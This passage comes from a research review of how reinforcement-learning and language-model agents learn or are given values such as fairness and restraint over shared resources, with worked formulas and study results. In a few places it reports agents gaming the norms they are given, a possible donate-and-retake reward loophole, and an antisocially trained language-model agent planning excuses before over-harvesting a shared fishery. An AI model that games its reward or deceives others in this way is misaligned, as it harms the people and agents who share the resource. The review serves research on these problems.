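People can also judge the rules under which a group shares what it produces. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design rules that people would vote for. In each of the game's ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund is a public good, not a stock that players can exhaust, but researchers have since tested a related AI planner with human players on a common-pool resource.

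The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and each of the three poor players contributes both of their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and the three other rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
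| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares create a social dilemma, because each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player. Rewarding players for the number of coins they give removes the dilemma but widens the rich player's lead. Rewarding them for the fraction of their coins they give helps the poor players, but the rich player in this example gives 5 coins and gets back 2.5. When the researchers tried this rule with people, the poor players learned to contribute more but the rich player did not.

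The AI received votes as its reward. Training it on live games would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. The researchers tested this rule on new groups of people, used the data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

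In the main test, 2,508 people played under two rules and then voted on which to use in a further game for more money. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against payment by coins given, and 54.5 per cent against payment by fraction given. Where starting wealth was most unequal, it had no advantage over payment by fraction given, winning 47 per cent of the vote. Like that rule, the AI's rule largely paid players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half.

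To find out whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained another AI on virtual players that maximised their own earnings. In a vote among 736 people, 57 per cent preferred the rule based on human behaviour. With unequal starting wealth, the other AI had learned to pay mostly the three poor players, who were a majority of the voters. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules did equally well.

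People voted after seeing what they earned under each rule, so their votes may reflect their earnings as well as their views on fairness. Even someone who cared only about money had reason to reject a rule that drove the rich player out of the fund. The AI's reward did not include fairness either, so it would have received the same reward for an unfair rule that was equally popular. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) describes how the AI's rule overpaid contributors when everyone started with the same wealth, and suggests this was because it helped participants learn more quickly that contributing was worthwhile.

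### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

One way to reduce the influence of self-interest is to ask people before they know how a choice will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this in a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) used it in five online experiments with 2,508 participants, 2,101 of whom remained after exclusions.

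Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with three bots and an AI assistant. Harvests ranged from very poor to very good across the group's four positions. Participants saw bar charts of the results of two principles and chose one for the assistant to follow. One principle was to help the worst-off players, and the other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those already doing well. One group chose behind the veil, before learning their positions, while a control group chose after learning theirs.

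The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing the principle of helping the worst-off. If half the control group chose that principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent chose it behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
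| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The estimate of the large effect in study 1 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, and the two biggest studies found much smaller effects. Study 5 suggests that the wording of the principles contributes to the effect, since participants still had the bar charts but no longer read that one principle would help the most disadvantaged. But a study of study 5's size could also have missed a moderate effect.

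After the game, the researchers moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. The veil did not necessarily make people more committed, because many in the control group had probably chosen the principle for their own benefit and so had no reason to keep it once it stopped benefiting them.

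Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in which principle people chose behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may be justifications rather than causes. Study 4 is harder to interpret as evidence of concern for others, because participants who knew they were playing with bots still favoured the worst-off. They may have been applying a rule about fair division whether or not anybody benefited.

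The study offers limited evidence about shared resources. Google DeepMind (2023) explains that the players harvested trees in separate territories, so one player's harvest left no less for the others. They shared only the assistant's help. The assistant carried out the chosen principle, so the experiments tested which principle people choose, not whether an agent can learn it. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say that other uses of AI might give different results and that they would like to see the experiment repeated in a wide range of cultures.

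A principle still has to become a reward or a score before an agent can learn from it, and the wording can matter. The assistant was to help those who were "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Taken literally, this means the assistant should keep helping the same player even after that player has overtaken everyone else. A reward equal to the smallest harvest in the group would instead direct help to whoever was behind at the time.

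### When people disagree

If half the judges want large harvests and half want equal shares, a single reward model fitted to all their answers may suit neither half. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by separating what a value means from how much a person cares about it. Two people can agree that one orchard is shared more fairly than another and still disagree about which orchard is better.

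The method requires two kinds of comparison. One asks which option does better on a particular value, such as fairness, and the other asks which option the person prefers overall. Answers of the first kind train one reward function per value, and everyone shares these functions. Answers of the second kind determine the weights, so that person *j* has the reward

Rⱼ = wⱼ₁R₁ + … + wⱼₘRₘ

where R₁ to Rₘ are the rewards for the m values and the weights add up to 1. Suppose orchard A scores 1 for harvest and 0.2 for fairness, while orchard B scores 0.6 and 1. A person who puts a weight of 0.2 on fairness gives A a total of 0.84 and B 0.68, and so prefers A. Somebody with a weight of 0.8 gives A 0.36 and B 0.92, and prefers B.

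The method sorts people into clusters and fits one set of weights to each cluster, rather than to each person. It alternates between assigning each person to the cluster whose weights best predict that person's choices and adjusting each cluster's weights to fit the people in it. More clusters predict individual choices better, but some may end up nearly identical, so the researchers also measure how often two clusters would choose differently.

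They tested this on data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two routes. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort. The model matched 80.7 per cent of the choices with one set of weights for everybody, and 84.5 per cent with three clusters. About 262 travellers were in a cluster of people who cared mainly about comfort, 88 in one for time, and 38 in one for cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, although the clusters were formed without information about trip purpose.

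The researchers computed the comfort labels from the routes, not from anything travellers said about comfort. They treated a route as more comfortable than another if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better in only one of these respects, as in 28 per cent of cases, the model was free to give it any comfort rating. The single-cluster model put almost all its weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it exploited this freedom. Its measure of comfort may therefore include other reasons for choosing a route. The model reproduced the labels perfectly, which shows that it learned the researchers' definitions but not that travellers agree with them.

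Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to agents that act over many steps. Their version repeatedly collects comparisons between episodes from its current policies during training, and it learns a policy for each cluster. In one task, 15 simulated people judged firefighters on professionalism and on saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 simulated people judged a car on reaching its destination, safety and comfort.

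The method predicted 97 per cent of overall preferences in the firefighter task and 91 per cent in the car task, compared with 92 and 89 per cent for an existing algorithm. It was less accurate about what some of the values meant. In the car task it predicted only 75 per cent of judgments about comfort, even though every simulated person defined comfort the same way. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of individual value systems, used firefighters again and a simulated road network. None of these tests involved a stock that the agents could use up.

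Applying the approach to a shared resource would also be difficult because the method assumes near-consensus about what each value means, which may not hold for fairness. Each of the three rules that Koster and colleagues compared with their AI's rule can be defended as fair, and people who disagree about which rule is fair will also disagree about which of two harvests is fairer. The clusters would then reflect different definitions of fairness as well as different priorities.

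The other difficulty is that there is only one lake. A train company can recommend a fast route to one traveller and a cheap one to another, but if one cluster wants to keep the lake full and another wants a large catch now, the agents cannot follow both policies. Even after learning what each cluster wants, the designers would still need a way to decide which policy the agents should follow, such as a vote or a choice behind a veil of ignorance.

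## Writing the value into the reward by hand

Researchers can also leave out human feedback and write the value into the agents' reward themselves. They define fairness or generosity in their simulation as a formula and train the agents on it. The formula may capture fairness badly, but anyone can inspect it. If the agents then strip the orchard, the fault must lie in the formula or the training, because there was no feedback to misread.

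*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) shows how knowing the intended value helps researchers trace a failure. The researchers trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, under a rule against attacking distant creatures. Some agents trained on a formula for the rule, and others on a neural network fitted to comparisons between recorded episodes, which the researchers had labelled with a rule of their own. None of those episodes contained more than one forbidden kill, and the network rated three forbidden kills above one. Agents trained on it scored about 1.5 points lower in the game and were no safer. Because the researchers knew what the network was supposed to learn, they could trace the error to the recordings.

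For shared resources, the hand-written value is usually a social preference, a term in an agent's reward that depends on what other agents receive. (Homeostatic rewards are hand-written too, but they concern only the agent's own needs.)

### Inequity aversion

An inequity-averse agent loses reward when it earns less than others and when it earns more. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

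Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The weight α penalises being behind, which the researchers liken to envy, and β penalises being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, two agents that earn 8 and 2 end up with

- 8 − 0.05 × 6 = 7.7 for the richer agent
- 2 − 5 × 6 = −28 for the poorer agent.

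The richer agent still has no reason to share. If it could hand over one apple, the rewards would be 7 and 3, and its total would fall to 6.8. Each apple it gave away would lower its own reward by 1 and narrow the gap by 2, so giving would raise its total only if β were above 0.5.

The poorer agent has a much stronger motive to act, and in Harvest and Cleanup it can fire a beam that fines the other agent 50 points. One hit would leave the poorer agent with 1 and the richer one with −42. The poorer agent's total would rise from −28 to about −1, although neither agent has gained an apple. The formula rewards an agent for closing a gap by any means, including making the other agent worse off.

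In a long game, agents earn their rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

Guilt helped in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected a lot of apples. Most of the group had to feel guilt for this to work, because selfish agents could easily exploit the guilty ones. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent in a group of five could sustain the orchard by fining the agents that picked too much.

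The researchers also built small games for two players in separate rooms. In one, a player could press a button that sent all its remaining apples to the other. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish agents, who had no reason to. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing from it. This is fairly direct evidence that training produced the preferences in the formula, including spite.

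### Social value orientation

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how a person wants rewards divided between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ\* − θ|

Here θ\* is the agent's target angle, and w sets the size of the penalty for missing it. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° is fully altruistic. If two agents earn 8 and 2, the richer one is at 14° and the poorer one at 76°. With targets of 45°, both are 31° off and lose the same amount, whereas under inequity aversion the poorer agent lost far more.

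The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so an agent with a target of 90° meets it exactly by earning nothing while the others earn something, whether they pick one apple each or a hundred. This is a rather weak form of altruism, because the agent can meet its target without helping the others earn more.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target, while those in mixed populations had targets that varied around an average. The equality score ranges from 0, when one agent earns everything, to 1, when all agents earn the same.

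| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists had the highest total in HarvestPatch but shared it very unequally. All thirty agents were given the same preference for others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. Most did the work that kept the resource going, while a few specialised in collecting the apples, against their own preferences.

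The mixed populations with an average of 75° did much better in Cleanup, in both total reward and equality. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the average target could explain the result instead. At 45°, the only average that allows a direct comparison, both kinds of population earned almost nothing in Cleanup, and the mixed populations' lead in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between populations.

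The researchers knew each agent's target, so they could check how closely its behaviour matched. They examined one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, stayed further from other agents and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples. However, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

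### Ethical embedding

A designer who adds a reward for good behaviour has to decide how large to make it. Agents may ignore a small one, and a large one may distract them from their own task. Ethical embedding looks for the smallest weight that works. Each agent trains on

R = R₀ + w · Rₑ

where R₀ is its individual reward and Rₑ its ethical reward. The weight w should be just large enough that the policy that puts ethics first also earns the most reward overall.

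Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, tried this in the Ethical Gathering Game. Five agents gather apples for 500 steps, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents have an 85 per cent chance of picking up an apple and inefficient ones only 15 per cent, so inefficient agents need help. The agents share a donation box that holds 15 apples.

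An agent's individual reward is 1 for each apple it collects, −1 for each step it spends below 40 apples and −1 for each apple it donates. Its ethical reward is 0.7 for donating when it has enough to survive, and −1 for taking from the box when it has enough. If the ethical reward has weight w, donating an apple when it has enough changes the agent's immediate total reward by 0.7w − 1, which is positive only if w is above about 1.43.

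To find the weight the agents needed in practice, the researchers first trained a reference group with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first. They then trained a group on the combined reward with w = 5. If its ethical score came close enough to the reference group's, they tried a lower weight; otherwise, they tried a higher one. After six rounds, they arrived at a weight of 2.5 for a world with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for a world with four.

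New agents trained with these weights learned to donate their surplus. All five agents survived in 100 per cent of runs in the first world and 98 per cent in the second, compared with 10 and 66 per cent without an ethical reward. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and barely improved their ethical returns.

These scores don't show how poorly the weakest agent did. In the second world, the one inefficient agent had an average individual return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 in the reference group, although survival rates were almost identical. It probably spent longer below 40 apples before help arrived, because the ethical reward counts donations regardless of how soon they reach someone.

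Rewarding the act of donating may also leave a loophole. As the rules are described, an agent could donate an apple, take it back once it no longer had enough, and donate it again for another reward of 0.7. The trained agents clearly did more than this, since the inefficient agents survived. But Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns of "norm avoidance", a general tendency of agents to game the norms they are given.

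An earlier version of ethical embedding guaranteed that agents would learn the ethical policy, but only under assumptions that rarely hold outside tiny worlds. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports an attempt to reuse the method in a simple world with a bridge. The method required a list of every possible state, and one version of even this simple world had too many to list by hand. The Ethical Gathering Game has more than 10⁶⁴ states. The newer version of ethical embedding can handle a world that large, but it no longer guarantees that agents will learn the ethical policy.

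### Combining altruism and fairness

An agent can care about how much others receive, how equal the shares are, or both. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine the two in one formula, which for two agents is

u = (α · r_self^ρ + (1 − α) · r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A lower α makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it more averse to inequality. In Cleanup the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an agent that earns 8 while its partner earns 2 has a utility of 3.2. If both earn 5, its utility rises to 5. If it earns 2 and its partner earns 8, its utility is 5.5, which is higher than for the equal split.

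The formula uses rewards still to come in the episode, not those already earned. This helps in Cleanup, where cleaning now produces apples later.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran each method ten times.

| Agents trained on | Reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both cleaned regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
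| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |

Agents with the combined preference also scored highest in Harvest, earning 0.72 points per step. Agents trained on the pair's average reward earned 0.58, selfish agents 0.49 and inequity-averse agents 0.43. These figures come from a single random seed, so they are weak evidence.

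The selfish agents in Harvest had an equality score of 0.99, the highest of the four, but left hardly any apples on the map. Two agents score as perfectly equal if they strip the trees at the same speed. This may be why strengthening the fairness preference made little difference in Harvest, while strengthening altruism prevented the decline in the harvest.

### Preferences without access to others' rewards

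A simulation can tell each agent what the others earned, but outside a simulation nobody can look up how rewarding an experience was for someone else. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) therefore have each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use what it learned to estimate the other agents' rewards from what they see and do. An agent that has earned 10 points by walking through a door will credit another agent with 10 for doing the same. During training, the agents still have access to one another's observations and actions, which is more access than people usually have.

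The researchers compared these agents with selfish ones and with agents that knew the others' true rewards, with eight training runs for each type. The simplest test was Escape Room, in which some agents must give up 1 point each to pull a lever so that the rest can leave and earn 10 each. Five agents can earn at most 17 points together. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever and earned 0. The best agents that estimated others' rewards and the best that knew them both reached 17.

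In Clean Up, the most productive group had a simple benevolent preference and knew the true rewards. Its five agents collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

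These inequity-averse agents also did better than inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards. But the estimating agents also had a look-ahead that took into account what each agent was likely to earn next, so the result doesn't mean that estimating rewards is better than knowing them. Without the look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. When agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead predicted the others' rewards poorly, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

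In Commons Harvest, the best agents that estimated rewards earned twice as much as selfish agents and ate their apples four times later on average. Benevolent agents that knew the true rewards earned even more in total, but nearly all the extra went to one agent. Inequity-averse agents with the true rewards finished with an average total of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or kept fining one another. Hughes and colleagues had used the same formula and found that envy sustained a very similar orchard, but the later study used seven agents instead of five, a different learning algorithm and its own weights.

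An agent that estimates others' rewards also assumes that they like what it likes. When two of the five Clean Up agents earned 2 points per apple instead of 1, the others could not tell. The agents that estimated rewards still shared more evenly than agents that knew the true rewards, but no group gave more or fewer apples to the agents that valued them more.

### Limits that apply to every episode

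If an agent loses a fixed amount of reward for each violation, several episodes with few violations can offset one with many. An agent that breaks a rule once in every episode has the same average penalty as one that breaks it ten times in every tenth episode. The second agent may do much more harm to a renewable resource, since many violations in a single episode can make the resource collapse.

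Singh and colleagues therefore score each episode separately. If R is the game score and v the number of violations, an agent with an allowance of one violation per episode receives

u = R / (1 + exp(−12(1.5 − v))) − v

An episode with a game score of 40 earns a reward of 40 with no violations, 38.9 with one and −1.9 with two, so the second violation cancels the whole game score. The agent's observations include its running totals, which show how much of the allowance is left.

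The researchers compared this rule with a fixed penalty per violation and with a method that adjusts the penalty to keep the *average* number of violations under a limit. In one task, killing a harmless creature was a violation. Among agents with similar average game scores, those trained under the new rule killed more than one creature in 0.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.3 per cent for the limit on the average and 13.8 per cent for the fixed penalty. Linking the penalty to each episode did not lower the game score any further.

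Another task was more like a commons. The agent was allowed to harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and each extra unit counted as a violation. It took more than one extra unit in 10 per cent of episodes under the new rule and in 55 per cent when the limit applied to the average. This result is less certain because it comes from only three training runs, one of which collapsed.

These Craftax experiments had only one agent, so no other agent could take the wood it left. In a group, every agent could stay within its own allowance while the group took too much. A fixed allowance would also have the same problem as a fixed quota in the GovSim fishery, where the safe catch shrinks as the stock shrinks.

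### Do the agents learn anything?

Someone could object that these experiments only show agents maximising the reward they are given. If an agent earns reward when others eat, and then helps them to eat, the researchers seem to have rewarded the behaviour directly rather than taught a value. The same objection applies to moral rewards for language models. It is especially strong for ethical embedding, where agents donated because the researchers had searched for a weight at which they would. Wei and colleagues chose α and ρ after trying several settings, so some of their success comes from that selection.

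A formula determines what each agent is rewarded for, but not what a group of such agents will do. The uniform altruists all had the same target, yet some became takers. Agents with a guilt term in their reward lost out to selfish ones. Inequity aversion kept one orchard alive but reduced another group's total to −1,935. The researchers wrote the value themselves, so misunderstood feedback cannot explain these results. The experiments isolate the question of whether a known value survives when agents learn alongside other learning agents.

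But I have no answer to the other half of the objection, that success shows only that agents behave as intended while they are rewarded for it.

 To find out whether the agents value fairness or restraint, a researcher has to change their partners or incentives after training.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) makes that demand central to a critique based on virtue ethics. It defines virtues as fairly stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change, which is close to what this report means by a learned value. The paper argues that fixed rules work badly in ambiguous situations and don't build lasting habits. It also argues that reducing several moral considerations to a single reward number hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to exploit that number.

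Ghasemi and Crowley would keep a separate score for each value and test agents by swapping their partners and reversing their incentives. They also favour penalising an agent for straying from a model of virtuous behaviour:

J = E[R] − λL

E[R] is the agent's expected reward, L measures how far its choices differ from the model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But the penalty is another hand-written term in a single objective, and someone still has to choose λ and the model. The two researchers ask whether any method can avoid reducing ethics to one number, and suggest that the problem may be built into standard reinforcement learning. Their later work with Singh records game score and violations separately, but still combines them into one number for training.

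Their argument is more useful for evaluation, where researchers don't have to combine the scores. The uniform altruists were the best population in HarvestPatch by total harvest, and only the separate equality score showed that a few agents had collected most of the apples.

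## Measuring the result and testing it in new conditions

When agents' interests conflict, researchers measure several aspects of a group's behaviour because no single number measures how well the group is doing. A large harvest, for example, may come from agents that share or from agents that shoot each other. Researchers then change the conditions to find out what produced the behaviour.

### Four measures of a group

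Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for their orchard. In an episode with N agents and T steps, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i.

- Efficiency is the group's reward per step: U = Σ Rᵢ / T
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σ Rᵢ)
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect reward: S = (1/N) · Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average step number of agent *i*'s rewards
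- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step: P = (NT − total steps in time-out) / T

Suppose four agents play Clean Up for 100 steps. Three of them eat 40 apples each, while the fourth only cleans the river and eats none. Efficiency, the number of apples eaten per step, is 120/100 = 1.2. To calculate the Gini coefficient, we first add up the differences between agents. Three pairs differ by 40 apples, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 240. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 120 = 960 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25, so equality is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the four agents took turns cleaning and ate 25 apples each, equality would rise to 1 but efficiency would fall to 1.0. A researcher who compared only efficiency would therefore prefer the first group, even though it exploits its cleaner.

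A high equality score can also hide a cleaner who earns nothing. When one agent gets nothing and the others get equal amounts, the formula gives 1 − 1/N, which is 0.86 for seven agents and 0.92 for twelve. When one agent takes everything, it gives 1/N. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe that case as a score of 0, but in a group of four it would be 0.25. They also count negative returns as zero, so an agent that lost 50 points in fines counts the same as one that found no apples.

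The sustainability score can also mislead. It is the average time step at which agents pick apples, so a group that picks steadily for 100 steps scores about 50, and one that strips the orchard within 20 steps scores about 10. But a group that waits for 90 steps and then strips everything scores about 95. An agent that only cleans and never picks an apple has no average time, so the measure leaves it out even though its cleaning kept the apples growing.

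In the orchard experiment, the four measures moved in different directions during training. Sustainability fell steadily through the first 900 games while efficiency was still close to its best, so the fall in sustainability was an early sign of the collapse. When efficiency and sustainability later recovered, peace declined because the agents were shooting each other more often.

Researchers also need figures for each agent, including its share of any work. *Social Priors* (2026) studied a fishery shared by five language-model agents. When the researchers took a group that could sustain the stock and replaced one agent with a differently trained model, no group reached month 12. The group's result alone could suggest that all five agents were careless, but each agent's monthly catch shows which one took too much. In one run, a model trained to be antisocial planned its excuses before it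 took its catch.

### Separating values from habits and incentives

An agent may leave apples on the trees out of habit, because restraint benefits it, or because it values what restraint achieves. Two kinds of change help separate these explanations. If restraint stops benefiting the agent but still helps the others, an agent that was following its incentives should stop, and one that has the value should continue. If restraint stops helping anyone, an agent with the value has no reason to continue, but one acting out of habit will.

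The tester also has to decide whether the agent may keep learning during the test. An agent with a frozen policy cannot discover new payoffs by trial and error, so it may show restraint only because it has not detected the change. But if the agent keeps learning from a selfish reward, training may erase a value it had. Running the test both ways helps, as does making the change visible to the agent.

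A new layout mainly tests for habit. An agent that picks skilfully on the new map but strips the trees probably learned restraint as a routine for the old one. An agent that gets lost and picks little has lost a skill, and the healthy trees it leaves behind say nothing about its values. Restraint that survives the move rules out a memorised route but not self-interest, because the new map usually rewards restraint as much as the old one did. (The six new kitchen layouts in the Overcooked study tested learned reward functions, not the agents' play.)

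New partners can help test whether an agent restrains its harvesting out of self-interest. The clearest test uses partners that limit their own harvest regardless of what the agent does, so the agent need not fear exploitation or retaliation. If the agent harvests more with these partners than it did with its old ones, its earlier restraint was probably meant to protect its own harvest. Partners that strip the trees make a poorer test, because even an agent that values the trees may conclude that the trees will be lost anyway.

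Disabling the punishment beam after training tests whether the agents' restraint depends on it. If they then over-harvest, either the threat of being hit or the temporary removal of agents that were hit had been protecting the trees. Perolat and colleagues instead disabled the beam from the start of training, which showed that the agents needed it to learn their more sustainable policies.

A known last round can test whether an agent cares about others if other agents inherit the apples that are left. An agent that takes them all anyway is putting itself first. If it leaves some, it may care about the heirs, or it may be repeating what it did in every earlier round. The tester can check by adding a version in which nobody inherits. An agent that still leaves apples is probably acting from habit, unless it values the trees themselves.

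### Changing the payoff

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a game where contributing is sometimes useless. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, then with probability p everyone loses whatever they kept.

If every player contributes 2 in each round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps 20, whereas each keeps an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, a contribution lowers the contributor's payoff and protects nobody, so neither self-interest nor concern for the group can explain it.

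The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. In the high-risk games alone, the contributions would have looked like sensible self-protection.

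The basic instructions called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target, but neutral wording did not change the pattern, so obedience probably does not explain it. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. Ignorance of the payoffs does not fully explain the pattern either, because several models correctly identified in separate questions which strategy paid more at different risks, yet kept contributing about the same amount.

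Huynh and colleagues also placed each model beside five scripted partners. In some groups, the partners never contributed, so the group could not reach the target. In others, they always contributed 4, so the group would reach the target without the model's help. Contributing nothing was the most profitable response in both cases, but no model did so, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

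Mixed groups showed how much one agent can matter when players know which round is last. If all six players contribute 2 each round, the pool holds 108 after nine rounds and needs 12 more to reach the target of 120. If one player then contributes nothing, the pool ends at 118 and the group fails. Groups of exact contributors often failed this way, but groups that had contributed extra earlier could still reach the target.

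Stopping early in such a group is usually a poor choice even for a selfish player. If the other five contribute, a player who contributes the last 2 units keeps 20 for certain. A player who withholds them has 22 but loses everything with probability p, for an average of 11 when p is 0.5. The player who stopped early may have misjudged the total, because the game did not display it and each model had to add up past contributions.

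The game also shows why payoffs within a group are a poor measure of cooperation. All six players face the same pool and the same risk. Unless the loss is certain, whoever contributes least has the highest expected payoff, even when that player caused the failure.

### How much testing would be enough?

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, give a precise standard for what a test should establish. Let V\*(s) be the most reward, by the human's own standard, that any policy can expect from state s, and let V(s) be what the tested policy can expect. The policy is aligned to within ε if

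V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

in every state. An average over common states is not enough.

In the GovSim fishery, five agents that always take 10 tons each a month do well from a full lake but soon empty one with only 60 tons left. With 11 months to go, they would catch 14 tons each. If they took 2 tons each in the first month and 10 in each later month, they would catch 102. If the human's reward is the catch per agent, the gap from that state is at least 88 tons, and a test that always began with a full lake would not detect it.

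Brown and colleagues specify how often a test may pass a misaligned agent or fail an aligned one. They prove that a tester cannot verify exact alignment just by asking an agent which actions it would take. However, they show that in theory a tester could verify alignment across infinitely many environments by observing an agent in only two, if the tester could design both. Their analysis assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward function, usually one built from features the tester knows. A neural network that has learned to pick apples by trial and error is not guaranteed to meet these assumptions, so researchers have to rely on many imperfect tests.

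### Two agents that learned the wrong goal

The tree-chopping agent studied by Shah and colleagues shows how a test can reveal a problem that the reward hides. The agent lives alone on a 10 by 10 grid that holds up to ten trees and never resets. With n trees standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11)

A new tree takes an average of about 3.5 steps to appear when nine trees are left, about 12 when one is left, and a million when none are left. Leaving the last tree standing is therefore worth far more than chopping it down.

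To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers took copies of its policy from different points in training and tested each one with a set number of trees. In these tests, trees regrew immediately, so the number stayed constant. The researchers then calculated the agent's affinity for trees:

affinity = (agent's reward − random agent's reward) / (greedy agent's reward − random agent's reward)

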